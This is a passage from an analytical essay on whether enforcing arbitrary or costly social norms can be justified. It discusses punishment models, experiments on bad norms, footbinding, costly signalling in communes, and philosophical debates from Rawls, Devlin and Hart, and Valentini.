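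This puts premise (2) in tension with premise (3), that silly rules demand little of people. The easier and safer a rule is to enforce, the less enforcing it shows about whether people will take serious risks. The argument is most convincing when the important rule is also easy and safe to enforce. In an office or a market, people can deter a cheat by refusing to deal with him, and someone who shuns a colleague for bad manners may well shun one for dishonesty. Enforcement of a strict dress code is much weaker evidence that anyone will step in to stop a beating, though it may be fair evidence that the neighbours will shun the attacker afterwards.

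## What happens when the enforced rule is costly

Suppose a group works as described in the silly-rules argument. Its members punish violations reliably, newcomers can see that they do, and a few easy rules of dress keep everyone in practice. The group can enforce its rule against theft, but it can just as well enforce a rule that makes people miserable for no reason. According to premise (5), the benefit to the group can outweigh a real burden on the targets. Whether that is true depends partly on how groups use reliable enforcement.

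### Stable, whatever the rule

Punishing takes effort and invites retaliation, so each member would do best to obey the rules and leave the punishing to others. If everyone does this, nobody punishes. *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) examines one solution, in which members also punish anyone who fails to punish. But this can sustain any rule, whether or not it benefits the group.

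The wool-coat rule shows how this works. Suppose that a village has such a rule and that obeying it makes each villager worse off by an amount k. Twenty neighbours can see whether a villager has her coat on, and each neighbour who punishes her for taking it off takes 1 unit from her. If a share p of the neighbours punish, she keeps it on as long as

k < 20p

If all of them punish, villagers will follow the rule for any value of k below 20. Suppose k is 10. A villager who takes off her coat saves 10 units but loses 20, so she leaves it on. A neighbour who doesn't punish a bare-armed villager saves half a unit but loses 20 when the others punish her for it. Nobody can gain by changing her behaviour alone, although everyone is 10 units worse off than they would be without the rule. Because nobody takes off her coat, nobody has to punish, so the rule takes almost no effort to maintain.

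The inequality does not depend on whether the coat is useful. The same is true of the fuller model in Henrich and Boyd's *Why People Punish Defectors* (2001), where each cooperator gives up C to produce a benefit B that the whole group shares. A person gets the same share of B whether or not she cooperates, so B cancels out when she compares the two. If N members each take r from anyone who defects, then, leaving mistakes aside, a person does better by cooperating when Nr is greater than C. Henrich and Boyd assume that B is larger than C because they want to explain useful cooperation, but the condition would be the same if B were zero or negative.

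Henrich and Boyd were also unhappy with the 1992 solution. It needs people to punish those who fail to punish, then those who fail to punish the non-punishers, and so on without end, which "seems like a mathematical trick". They replace it with conformity. People tend to copy whoever is doing well, but they also tend to copy whatever is common, and Henrich and Boyd give this second tendency a weight between 0 and 1. Conformity could sustain cooperation without any punishment only if the weight were more than one half, but then no new practice could ever spread.

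Keeping up *punishment* takes far less. Where nearly everyone obeys, the only violations are mistakes, so people who punish give up hardly more than people who don't. Occasions to punish a non-punisher are rarer still, because two people have to slip up first. If e is the chance of a mistake and f is what one act of punishment takes out of the punisher, the weight on conformity needed to sustain i levels of punishment is roughly

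(ef/r)(Ne)^(i−1)

With 20 members, a 1% mistake rate and f equal to half of r, this comes to 0.005 for one level, 0.001 for two and 0.0002 for three. A very slight tendency to do what others do can therefore keep the top level stable. Each level then supports the one below it, down to the original rule.

Conformity can also keep a costly rule in place when sanctions are too mild to deter someone who considers only her losses. By Henrich and Boyd's formula, a weight of about 0.09 on conformity is enough to sustain the rule if the punishment a person expects is only 90% of what she loses by obeying.

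In the model, competition between groups works against bad rules. Groups whose members do well may grow faster, win more wars or be copied by people in neighbouring groups, so groups that require a useless coat should lose ground over time because the coat lowers their average payoff. This is a reasonable expectation for a rule that burdens everybody, but a rule that badly hurts a tenth of the members may barely change the average. Competition also acts on all of a group's rules together. A group with firm property rules and an oppressive dress code will probably do better than a disorderly neighbour with neither, and its imitators may adopt the dress code along with the property rules. The fact that successful groups have costly rules is therefore poor evidence that those rules contributed to their success.

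The 2018 simulations therefore don't show that groups adapt when their rules are bad. Members left when too few bystanders punished, but never because the rules were bad, since every important rule in that model benefits the victim by assumption. In the village of coats, a member who learned the same way would see punishers everywhere and conclude that she should stay.

### An experiment with a losing investment

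People might behave better than the theory predicts, punishing to defend useful rules but refusing to defend harmful ones. Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, with a game that economists normally use to show the benefits of punishment.

In a standard public goods game, members of a group can put money into a common pot. The experimenters increase the pot and divide it equally, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each member earns more by keeping her own money. Punishment usually raises contributions, which helps everyone in the long run. Abbink and colleagues kept the game but removed the reason to contribute.

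In an experiment in Melbourne, 232 students played in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, a student received 30 units and could contribute up to 20. In some groups, each unit contributed paid 0.25 to every member, so the group got back 1 unit. In the others, it paid 0.2 to every member, so the group got back only 0.8. If all four students in one of these groups contributed the maximum, each ended the round with 26 units instead of 30. In half of the groups, students saw what the others had contributed and could then pay 1 unit to deduct 3 from any of them. The experimenters shuffled the players' labels after every round so that nobody could take revenge on a particular punisher.

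| What the group gets back per unit | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 3.4 |

Punishment raised contributions in both games, and both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.002 and p = 0.007). Of the students who could punish, 72% did so at least once. In most cases, students who contributed more than the others in their group paid to punish those who contributed less, even though contributing wasted money.

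In the losing game, the extra contributions alone left each student 10.8 units worse off over the 20 rounds, less than 2% of what they received. Groups also gave an average of 39 penalty points in the first 19 rounds. If each point destroyed 4 units, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the person punished, that is another 39 units per member, so on average enforcing the rule did more damage than obeying it. Groups varied widely, though, with half giving 12 points or fewer and one giving 277.

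Abbink and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether a norm explained this. They showed the instructions for the losing game to 115 people, who rated how socially appropriate each possible contribution was. Participants could win a bonus by giving the most common answer, so they had a reason to report what they thought others would say. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate. On average, participants rated contributions above 5 as appropriate and lower ones as inappropriate, whether or not the instructions mentioned punishment.

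Some participants also saw how a real group had played the first 19 rounds. The more punishment they saw, the more strongly they condemned contributing nothing (the rank correlation between punishment seen and approval of contributing nothing was −0.665). Abbink and colleagues take this as a sign that punishment helps sustain the norm. The result is suggestive, but these 30 people saw only 15 different groups between them, and groups that punished more may also have contributed more. If the interpretation is right, it is awkward for the silly-rules argument, because people who watch others enforce a rule would come to think that the rule should be enforced, as well as learning that the group enforces it.

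The experiment is a limited guide to arbitrary rules, because contributing in the losing game is not silly in the technical sense. Each unit contributed gives the other three members 0.2 each, so contributing is generous even though it destroys value overall. The students probably brought with them a rule of fairness that works well in most of life, and Abbink and colleagues suggest that fairness or generosity explains the norm. People might be less willing to pay to enforce a rule that helps nobody. The norm was also only partly effective, since students in the losing game kept more than four fifths of the money they could have contributed. Still, the result shows that people who can punish do not reliably check whether the rule they are enforcing does any good.

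### Enforcing a rule that one rejects

The Melbourne students seem to have believed in their norm, but people may also enforce a rule they privately dislike. In *The Emperor's Dilemma*, Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) proposed that someone who obeys a rule only to fit in worries that others will notice. To look sincere, she criticises people who break it. Her criticism adds to the pressure on everyone else, and some of them then do the same.

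To find out whether this could spread through a whole population, Centola and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. A few were believers, who always followed the rule and enforced it when they saw too many violations. The rest privately opposed it, with convictions ranging in strength from 0 to 0.38. Each opponent took the share of its neighbours who were pressing others to obey and subtracted the share pressing them not to. If the result was greater than the opponent's conviction, the opponent obeyed. If it was greater by at least 0.125, or one neighbour in eight, the opponent also enforced the rule.

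If three believers live next to one another, an opponent who borders all three sees three of her eight neighbours enforcing the rule, a share of 0.375. She will enforce it too if her conviction is below 0.25, as it is for about two thirds of the opponents. Her own neighbours then see more enforcement, so some of them join in, and the process repeats. In the simulations, five believers living close together could bring 995 opponents to obey the rule and enforce it against one another. Adding as many fanatical opponents as there were believers did not prevent this. By the end, the believers had stopped enforcing the rule because they no longer saw any violations.

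The process failed when the believers lived far apart, when every agent could observe every other, and when Centola and colleagues replaced more than a tenth of the ties between neighbours with ties to random strangers. In each case, agents saw more accurately how few people supported the rule. This qualifies the claim that silly rules make a group legible. Watching more interactions helps a person only if those interactions are a fair sample. Someone who watches the same eight frightened neighbours for longer will become more confident that the rule has wide support, even though it doesn't.

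Even more surprisingly, letting agents gradually adopt the beliefs they were pretending to hold made the rule collapse. Converts no longer had to prove their sincerity, so they stopped criticising others. This reduced the pressure on the remaining opponents, and eventually two thirds of the population refused to obey.

Centola and colleagues presented the model as a thought experiment and knew of no field evidence that clearly favoured it over other explanations. One rival explanation is that most people would not enforce the rule, but nobody knows this. Such a norm collapses as soon as one person breaks it and goes unpunished, whereas a norm that people do enforce, for whatever reason, is much more robust.

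*The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) provides laboratory evidence for insincere enforcement. In the first study, 52 students tasted three cups of nonalcoholic wine. Two held the same wine, and the third held that wine with vinegar added. Each student saw ratings from four other tasters, all simulated by a computer, who rated one of the identical wines far below the other and even below the one with vinegar. The student then gave a rating, after which a fifth simulated taster rated the identical wines equally. Just over half of the students followed the majority in rating one of the identical wines below the other.

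Everyone then graded the others' skill as tasters. Students who had gone along with the majority graded the lone dissenter lower than the majority when their grades were public, but higher when their grades were private. Students who had not gone along graded the dissenter higher in both cases.

The second study replaced the wine with deliberate nonsense, which the researchers attributed to a distinguished Harvard professor. Students who rated it in private gave it between a C and a D on average, while those who had first seen four others praise it gave it about a B minus. Again, those who had praised it gave the lone critic lower grades in public, but in private they graded the critic and the admirers about the same. A third study found that the tactic works, since onlookers judged a person who criticised a dissenter to be more sincere than one who didn't.

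These experiments were small and dealt with matters on which students could easily doubt their own judgement. Students enforced the norm by giving someone a bad grade, which required no sacrifice from them. When Willer and colleagues ran a pilot in which the majority praised the vinegar wine, the students trusted their own sense of taste and did not conform. People may need real uncertainty or stronger pressure before they enforce something they think is wrong.

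Onlookers are not always fooled, either. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017) point out in *Faking It Is Hard to Do* that the students in those experiments had to give their opinion of the dissenter, so anyone who didn't criticize him would seem to side with him. In ordinary life, a bystander can usually keep quiet and claim she noticed nothing, so people may wonder why she chose to speak up. In their study, online participants read stories about students discussing alcohol on campus. Participants became suspicious of an enforcer who spoke up unprompted in a setting where people had reason to hide their own violations, but not of one whom the group had asked for her view. Insincere enforcement is therefore most likely where everyone has to take a position, such as in a public vote or a loyalty oath.

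It hardly matters to someone deciding whether to break a rule whether its enforcers are sincere. By the end of the simulation, nearly all her neighbours will punish her if she breaks it. Insincere enforcement is therefore good evidence that violators will be punished, but very poor evidence that anybody supports the rule, because almost none of her neighbours do and she never sees the few believers enforce it. It is also weak evidence about other rules, since a person who scolds the bareheaded out of fear for her own reputation will confront a thief only if keeping quiet about theft would look equally bad.

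### Footbinding

For about a thousand years, many Chinese families bound their young daughters' feet. The binding broke bones, often caused infections and left many women hardly able to walk. The test suggested earlier is to imagine the same act in a society with no views about it. Foot-binding would have helped nobody there, so the rule was arbitrary as well as harmful.

*Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), by the political scientist Gerry Mackie, gives the best-known explanation of why footbinding lasted. Families bound their daughters' feet because they expected that no respectable family would otherwise accept the girls as brides. Each family's expectation was correct as long as the others shared it. A mother who hated the practice could still be right that giving it up alone would ruin her daughter's marriage prospects. She reasoned like the villager in the wool coat, except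 that the penalty was her daughter's rejection as a bride instead of a fine from twenty neighbours.

Unlike the model of Centola and colleagues, Mackie's account does not need anyone to pretend. However, Willer and colleagues count infibulation (a severe form of female genital cutting), the other practice in Mackie's title, among customs that people feel pressed to support in public while doubting them in private. In both Mackie's account and the Centola model, a rule can last for centuries without benefiting the group, and its long life is little evidence of what people want.

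The way footbinding ended supports Mackie's explanation. Reformers in the late nineteenth century argued against the practice and told people that the rest of the world did without it. They also founded societies whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. A family that joined could leave its daughters' feet unbound and still marry them to the sons of other members. Mackie reports that in Tinghsien, a conservative rural district south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and to zero by 1919.

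If most families had valued footbinding for its own sake, a pledge should have made little difference. Mackie's evidence is historical, and China was changing in many other ways during those years, so the pledges alone cannot explain the change. But its speed is consistent with families keeping up the practice mainly because others did. The case also shows that a group can drop a costly rule when its members publicly declare together that they will no longer enforce it.

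### Costs that keep out the uncommitted

So far the evidence counts against costly rules. The best argument for them is that the burden itself makes them useful. Religious groups often require members to dress oddly, give up ordinary pleasures or spend long hours in worship. The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992) that these burdens solve a free-rider problem. A congregation offers friendship, help in hard times and the warmth of shared worship, and these all depend on what members contribute. They also attract people who want to receive without giving, who make the group worse for everyone else.

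Suppose a committed member gets 12 units of benefit from belonging to a group of equally committed people, but only 5 from one full of free riders. If the group imposes a dress rule that has no direct benefit and takes 5 units from everyone who follows it, free riders leave, because they would lose more than the 4 they gain from membership. Committed members are left with 12 − 5 = 7, which is more than the 5 they had before.

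If the rule required only a ribbon on the sleeve, which took 1 from each member, the free riders would wear the ribbon and stay. The dominance argument for choosing the ribbon over the coat therefore fails here, because members show that they are committed by bearing the burden. In this example, the rule has to take more than 4 from each member to drive out free riders, but less than 7 to leave the committed better off.

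Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler tested a related prediction in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003). They used records of 83 communes in nineteenth-century America to count each one's burdensome requirements, such as giving up meat, tobacco, private property or contact with outsiders. Religious communes with more requirements lasted longer, but the number of requirements made no clear difference among secular communes.

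The finding about religious communes fits the case for costly rules, but it is only a correlation. Founders who attract unusually devoted followers can ask more of them and keep them longer, and a commune that lasts has more time to add rules. Some of the requirements were also useful in themselves, since giving up alcohol may reduce quarrels and save money. A commune's survival also doesn't show that its members were better off.

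The finding about secular communes is harder to reconcile with the theory. If burdens worked only by driving out free riders, they should have worked there too. Sosis and Bressler argue that religious belief gives a sacrifice a meaning that members cannot easily question, whereas members of a secular commune may ask what it is for. If so, a burden helps only when members believe in the rule that imposes it, and an observer cannot infer that belief from seeing the rule enforced.

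### When a bad norm accompanies good behaviour

Another argument for costly norms is that following one shows goodwill, which others repay. Kamijo, Kira and Nitta (2020) explored this idea in *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions*, using the same losing investment as in Melbourne. Their 132 Japanese students again played in groups of four for 20 rounds, and each unit contributed again returned only 0.8 to the group. This time players kept the same labels throughout, so they could learn how the others behaved. After contributing, players in some groups could punish each other, some could reward each other, some could do both, and some could do neither. Punishing took 4 points from the punisher and 12 from the other player, while rewarding took 4 from the giver and gave 12 to the other player.

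| Options after contributing | Average contribution (of 20) | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 29.2 |
| Punish | 5.4 | 25.9 |
| Reward | 7.2 | 40.6 |
| Punish or reward | 10.8 | 36.6 |

Groups whose members could reward each other contributed more to the losing investment and still ended up with the highest payoffs. Players gave more rewards to those who contributed more. Among groups with both options, those that contributed more also earned more (r = 0.80, p = 0.017), but there were only eight such groups, and the pattern did not appear where players could only reward. Kamijo and colleagues conclude that people follow a bad norm as a kind of investment, expecting others to treat them well in return.

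The payoffs alone do not show that the norm helped. Each reward gives the recipient 12 points and takes 4 from the giver, for a net gain of 8. Players in the reward-only groups gave 1.5 rewards each per round, which raised the average payoff by 12 points, while their contributions lowered it by 1.4. If they had given as many rewards but contributed nothing, they would have earned 42 points instead of 40.6. So the norm helped only if it led people to give rewards they would not have given otherwise.

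A second study, with 116 students, partly tests whether goodwill declines when people follow a harmful norm less. In half of the groups, Kamijo and colleagues stressed that contributing made the group poorer and had players work out the loss themselves. Where players could not reward or punish each other, this almost eliminated contributions, which averaged 0.4 instead of 4.7. Where they could, contributions were a third lower, at 9.3 instead of 14.0. Kamijo and colleagues rightly emphasise that people kept contributing although they understood the waste. But goodwill did not decline along with contributions. Players gave almost exactly as many rewards (1.40 per round instead of 1.42), and the average payoff was slightly higher, at 36.5 instead of 35.5.

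Kamijo and colleagues warn that abolishing an inefficient norm might damage the relationships that formed around it. That could happen, and their suggestion to replace the norm with a less harmful one is sensible. But their results show little sign of such damage, at least when the norm only weakens. A more direct test would compare these groups with groups whose members could reward each other but had no losing investment to contribute to.

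The benefit also came from rewards, while the silly-rules argument is about punishment. Players who could only punish ended up with the lowest payoffs, well below those of players who could neither punish nor reward. The increase in their contributions was small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment does not confirm the Melbourne result, though it had too few groups to be strong evidence against it.

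### Who chooses the cost

Costly signalling gives premise (5) some support, because under some conditions a burdensome and otherwise useless rule can leave the people who bear the burden better off. But those conditions are strict, and many enforced rules don't meet them.

Following a costly rule shows a person's commitment only if that person chose the burden. A convert who gives up tobacco to join a commune shows that she values membership more than smoking. A girl whose mother bound her feet showed nothing about herself, and the binding revealed little even about her parents, since nearly every family did it.

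People also have to be able to leave, because the rule works by making free riders leave. The free rider who gains 4 from membership and loses 5 by following the dress rule will leave if he ends up with 0. But if leaving means forfeiting property worth 3, he will follow the rule and stay, because he loses 1 by staying and 3 by leaving. The group still bears the whole burden of the rule but no longer finds out who is committed. Severe punishment for disobedience has the same effect on people who cannot leave, because they obey whatever they think of the group.

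This puts costly signalling at odds with the mechanism it is supposed to support. Strong enforcement makes reluctant people obey, and the more of them obey, the less anyone can learn from obedience. A strict congregation avoids the problem if its harshest punishment is expulsion. A school, a village with no neighbours or a state usually cannot rely on reluctant members leaving.

Finally, the burden has to be lighter, relative to the gains from membership, for the committed than for the uncommitted. A rule that is hard on people for reasons unrelated to commitment will drive out the wrong ones. If a dress code is much harder to follow with one type of hair than with another, the people who give up will mostly be those with that type of hair, however devoted they are. The rule then benefits members who find it easy to follow and harms people who would have made good members.

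A group that meets all these conditions may not meet them for long. The founders of a commune choose its rules, enjoy the company of people as committed as themselves, and can go home if they change their minds. Their children grow up under the same rules without having chosen them, and may have no other home to go to. Even if the rules stay just as strict and well enforced, the children's obedience no longer shows which of them want to belong.

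## Whether a benefit to the system can justify the cost to the target

Step (6) of the silly-rules argument is that members may enforce a rule if the group gains more than the targets lose. This step needs its own argument. Suppose a strict commune is better off for its dress rules, even after subtracting what its children lose. A child who never chose the rules and gets little from them can still ask what entitles her neighbours to punish her, and pointing to the commune's net gain does not answer her question.

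### Four acts

People can support a silly rule in several ways, and each needs a different justification.

| Act | Who loses by it | What a justification has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying the rule | The person who obeys | Very little, if she accepts the loss |
| Criticising a violator | The violator, usually slightly | That the critic has a reason to object |
| Punishing a violator | The violator, by the size of the sanction | That she is liable to punishment and the sanction is not excessive |
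| Introducing a new rule | Everyone it will bind, for as long as it lasts | That those people get something for it and no lighter rule would do |

A guest who thinks wearing black to a funeral is pointless can do it anyway without having to justify it to anyone. Punishing another guest for wearing red is harder to justify, because the loss falls on someone who may not have agreed to bear it. Introducing a rule is harder still to justify, because the person inventing it could have chosen a less burdensome rule, or none, while a punisher can at least say that the rule already exists and that people care about it.

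The line between criticism and punishment is blurred. Linda Radzik's *Defining Social Punishment* adapts a definition from the literature on criminal punishment, describing it as "authorized, intentional, reprobative, reactive harming". That is, someone with the standing to do so deliberately harms a person she believes has broken a rule, in a way that expresses disapproval. Pointedly shunning a guest at the graveside for not wearing black is punishment, but quietly telling her that mourners here wear black is not, because it isn't meant to harm her.

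The two versions of the silly-rules argument support different acts. Nobody gets punished in the 2018 model, so the information version supports, at most, letting people know that one would object. Outside the model, people can fake such signals, so onlookers may need to see some real punishment. The practice version requires punishment, since the berry agents got better at enforcement by hitting one another.

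### Adding up gains and losses

Consequentialists judge acts and rules only by their results, so for them step (6) needs almost no further argument. If enforcing a rule does more good than anything else the group could do, they hold that members should enforce it.

This is a good case in some circumstances. If ten onlookers' confidence in enforcement has been badly shaken, the earlier estimate implies that seeing how one bystander reacts is worth about 0.08R to each onlooker for every later important interaction in which that onlooker is the victim. That comes to about 0.8R if each has one such interaction. If the reaction is a sharp word, the violator probably loses less than that. But a sharp word hurts the violator just as much in front of ten settled members, and it gives them no useful information because one observation cannot change their decisions.

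A consequentialist also has to count what targets lose by obeying. With nine silly interactions for every important one, the break-even compliance cost was only about 0.037R, before subtracting the cost of sanctions. Many costly rules fail this test without any appeal to rights.

Even if a compulsory wool coat is better than having no silly rules, the group could require a ribbon instead, announce publicly that its rules still apply, or leave members to watch how their neighbours deal with theft. The 2018 and 2022 experiments compare groups with more and fewer silly rules, which is a sensible way to find out what the rules do but cannot show that a particular costly rule is the best choice.

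Enforcement also helps a bad rule persist. In the village of coats, obeying takes 10 units from each villager, and each neighbour who punishes takes 1 from anyone without a coat. If twelve villagers punish, everyone keeps her coat on. If three of the twelve stop, a villager without a coat loses at most 9, which is less than the 10 she loses by obeying, so villagers take their coats off. If the other nine then stop punishing too, everyone is 10 units better off than before. Someone who keeps punishing to make enforcement more visible may therefore do much more harm than she realises.

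More often, if one person stopped punishing, nothing would change, because nearly everyone else would continue. A consequentialist may then prefer to judge the whole practice instead of the single act.

### Punishment as a show for onlookers

In *Two Concepts of Rules*, Rawls (1955) used this distinction to defend utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that aims at people's welfare. In his example, a boy who asks why a man went to jail yesterday is told that the man robbed a bank. If the boy asks why people put one another in jail at all, the answer is that it protects everybody. Legislators look ahead to the effects of having a penal system, while judges look back at what the accused did. A utilitarian can therefore support the system for its benefits without letting judges sentence people for the good of society.

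Rawls was answering an objection from the philosopher E. F. Carritt. Carritt argued that if a cruel crime became common and nobody could catch the criminals, a utilitarian would have to approve of hanging an innocent man whom everyone believed to be guilty. Rawls asks who would have the authority to do this, and imagines an institution called "telishment". Under telishment, senior judges and ministers may frame an innocent man during a wave of crime whenever they think it would benefit society.

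He thinks the institution would almost certainly fail, because nobody could check the officials, and people would never know whether a convicted man was guilty or whether they might be next. Punishment works rather like a system of prices, which gives people a reason to avoid certain acts, and telishment would be like changing those prices at random every day.

Telishment, the punishment of an innocent person to deter others, is a useful test for the silly-rules argument because its whole value lies in what it shows onlookers. The information version attributes the same kind of value to punishing someone for a bare head. If that value were enough to justify punishment, it would not matter whether the person had broken the rule, as long as onlookers thought so. The practice version has a similar problem. Marking berry agents at random would give the others more practice at punishing, but doing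 the same to people would mean punishing the innocent.

Punishing someone for breaking a silly rule is more defensible than telishment, because the rule is public, she did break it, and she could have avoided the sanction by obeying. Rawls's practical objections to telishment do not apply here. But much of the justification then comes from fair warning and the chance to comply, which protect the target whether or not onlookers learn anything. These protections weaken as the rule gets harder to obey. For example, a school's hair rule leaves little choice to a pupil who would have to straighten her hair every morning, even though she has fair warning.

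Two features of Rawls's defence do not apply to silly rules. He assumes that utilitarian criminal laws forbid acts that would spread "terror and alarm" if society tolerated them, so retributivists, who think punishment must be deserved, can agree that offenders deserve it. Going bareheaded spreads no terror, so retributivists have no such reason to agree that it deserves punishment. Rawls also relies on a division between legislators and judges. In a group that polices itself, a rule lasts only because bystanders enforce it, so a bystander cannot excuse herself by saying she is merely applying a rule somebody else made.

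Rawls rejects telishment because it would probably work out badly. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare raise the question of whether utilitarian considerations would definitely lead us to reject it. Someone who wants a firmer guarantee against it can adopt the alternative that Rawls describes but sets aside, which is to seek the greatest benefit for society without violating anyone's rights. On that view, a benefit to the group can never justify enforcing a rule if doing so violates the target's rights.

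### Devlin and Hart

A very similar dispute followed a 1957 report by a British government committee under John Wolfenden, which recommended decriminalizing homosexual acts between consenting adults in private because some private immorality was "not the law's business". The judge Patrick Devlin (1959) attacked this reasoning in *The Enforcement of Morals*. He argued that a society is made by its shared ideas about good and evil and disintegrates when it loses them, so it may protect its morality by law just as it protects its government against treason.

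Devlin thought a moral rule could serve this purpose without being correct. In his example, a non-Christian in England must accept monogamy because English society has adopted it, rightly or wrongly, and would collapse if it were removed. This is close to the silly-rules argument, since in both cases the reason for enforcing a rule is its benefit to the system. But Devlin feared that people would stop sharing moral beliefs, while the danger in the 2018 model is that members stop trusting one another to punish.

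Devlin was also more cautious than his reputation suggests. He wanted the law to allow as much freedom as the integrity of society permitted, to respect privacy as far as possible, and to punish only what people strongly condemned, not everything the majority disliked. He warned that a law which seems arbitrary and illogical eventually "forfeits respect". If that is true of silly laws, enforcing them could weaken the system they are supposed to protect. In 1965 Devlin publicly supported decriminalising homosexual acts, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Limits of Law*, his private letters contradict the assumption that he had changed his mind. Evidently he could believe that society may enforce its morality and still oppose enforcing a particular rule.

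The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied to Devlin in several works during the 1960s. His main objection was that Devlin had made a large factual claim with hardly any evidence. Several European countries had decriminalised homosexual acts long before, despite strong public disapproval, and had not disintegrated. Bassham (2012) reviews the exchange in *Legislating Morality*.

Hart also thought that Devlin sometimes confused change with collapse. If a society consists of its shared moral ideas, then any change in them ends that society and starts another. That would be true by definition, so it could not show that the change was bad or that anyone should prevent it. Devlin answered that he thought immorality, like subversion, could endanger society, not that every immoral act did. Bassham accepts the clarification but agrees with Hart, because Devlin still needed evidence of a serious danger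 and never provided it.

Most criminal law theorists in the mid-1960s thought that Hart had clearly won his debate with Devlin. But Lacey (2022), in *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited*, reports that well over half of the contributors to a 2013 journal issue marking the fiftieth anniversary of Hart's book thought Devlin had the better of the argument.

The 2018 simulations describe a mechanism that Devlin's side lacked, by which rules that protect nobody directly could help hold a group together. They also give his side a way to tell change from collapse, which it had lacked. A simulated group collapses when its members leave, which is different from adopting new rules. A defender of Devlin can now say that his worry is at least coherent.

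The simulations do not meet Hart's demand for evidence, because they contain no data about real societies. They also do not support preserving any particular rule, whereas Devlin was defending specific institutions that he thought English society could not do without. Suppose a group has 90 silly rules and 10 important ones, all of which apply equally often, so that the density of silly rules is 0.9. If the group drops one silly rule, the density is still 0.899. It could also replace the rule with a milder one and keep the density at 0.9.

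Whether the benefit justifies the cost may also depend on whether the society ought to survive. In the adaptability test, a quick collapse counted as a success because the group was no longer protecting its members. Hart made a similar point on moral grounds, arguing that it might be better for a society devoted to cruelly persecuting a minority to disappear.

One argument for enforcement, which Hart called the conservative thesis, does not depend on whether society would otherwise disintegrate. It holds that the majority may protect its moral environment from change because it values that environment. Bassham doubts that Devlin held this view but thinks it easier to defend than the claim about disintegration. He prefers the reply of Joel Feinberg and Andrew Altman, who argue that the thesis gives too little weight to individual autonomy and rights. For example, a society may not restrict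 someone's religion just because it feels that her worship might subtly change the moral environment for the worse.

### Using people as means

A common objection, usually traced to Kant, is that trading one person's loss for other people's gain treats that person merely as a means. If a group punishes a woman for her bare head so that onlookers can learn who punishes, it seems to use her loss to get information.

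One reply is that enforcement does not always use its target merely as a means. People use one another as means all the time, for example when they buy bread from a baker, and this is fine as long as they also respect the other person's own aims. A member who relies on the group's protection benefits when everyone knows that enforcement is reliable. If she also accepts the rules, bearing an occasional rebuke is part of her contribution to a system that benefits her too.

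This reply is good, but it covers only members who both benefit from the system and accept the rule. When silly rules bind a small minority, its members can lose more by obeying than they gain in protection, and it would then be false to tell them that the system benefits them. Others may benefit overall but never have accepted the rule, and giving people a benefit they didn't ask for is a weak ground for punishing them. The framework behind the 2018 model doesn't guarantee either benefit or acceptance for people who only have to obey.

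The enforcer's motive may also matter. Most people who object to a woman's bare head do so because they think it is wrong. They may be mistaken, but they aren't using her to send a message, and anything onlookers learn is a by-product. Someone who has read the silly-rules papers and scolds her only to make enforcement more visible *is* using her. This may not even count as punishment on the definition that Radzik adopts. Her example is a sheriff who traps a criminal in a cave to stop him testifying about bribes. The sheriff harms a guilty man, but for a purpose unrelated to the man's crime. The silly-rules argument may therefore be better at explaining why people punish than at justifying it.

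### Respect for other people's norms

A rule may also deserve obedience because people care about it. Laura Valentini (2024), in *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?*, argues that people have a duty to respect one another's commitments, meaning the firm intentions by which they direct their lives. The duty can be outweighed, and it applies only if the commitment is authentic and morally permissible and respecting it is not too burdensome. A social norm exists because enough people are committed to it as a standard for everyone, so breaking the norm disregards their commitment. She therefore thinks visitors to a Hindu temple ought to take off their shoes even if the shoes are new and perfectly clean.

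In *Respect for Persons and the Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, Valentini argues against the view that a norm matters only when breaking it would do some independent wrong, such as endangering people, disappointing legitimate expectations or free-riding. She gives the example of a family at a campsite who use their neighbour's grill while he is out, clean it and put it back. He never notices and loses nothing, but the family still seems to have done something wrong, and she thinks only the local property norm can explain why. The argument depends on readers sharing her intuitions, and she admits that another of her examples, stopping at a red light on an empty road at night, would persuade many Germans but few southern Italians.

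If she is right, people can have a duty to follow even a completely useless rule, for a reason unrelated to making enforcement visible. The duty is stronger when the norm is more central to its supporters' sense of who they are. A guest in an Awá village would therefore have a fairly strong reason to respect the customs about arrows, while an office worker would have a weak reason to type "best regards".

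Valentini's conditions exclude many enforced rules. A member of a lower caste has no duty to keep away from higher castes, however sincerely the higher castes want it, because their commitment denies her equal status. Commitments held only because of coercion do not count either. Valentini suggests testing whether a commitment is genuine by asking whether people would still support the norm on reflection if nobody punished violations. Most of the agents in Centola and colleagues' simulation would fail that test, because they enforced a rule they privately opposed.

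She also considers people who support a norm because they fear the disorder that would follow without it. Anyone who accepts the silly-rules argument is in this position. She thinks their commitment may be genuine if they really value stability, but that it is doubtful if they would reject the norm on reflection and go along only because the consequences of deviating look as bad as a threat.

A duty to obey a norm does not settle what others may do to someone who breaks it. Valentini distinguishes norms that give people rights from those that don't. A queue-jumper violates the rights of everyone he cuts ahead of, but a student who stays seated while an Oxford college says grace acts wrongly without violating anyone's rights. Most silly rules are like the rule about grace. Others may blame the student, but nobody has lost anything that a penalty could restore.

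### The ethics of informal punishment

Most philosophy of punishment is about punishment by the state, whereas bystanders enforce silly rules mostly by disapproval and exclusion. Radzik quotes John Stuart Mill's warning that such treatment can be harder to escape than political oppression because it reaches into everyday life. Mill still approved of it for people who harm others, but not for people who harm only themselves. By his standard, breaking a rule that protects nobody is not a reason to punish someone.

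In the book by Radzik, Bennett and colleagues (2020), Radzik argues that social punishment should aim to press wrongdoers to make amends. According to a review by Messina, in *Everyday Punishment*, Radzik requires that the person punished has done something wrong and that the punishment aims at that person's own moral improvement, not just at deterring others.

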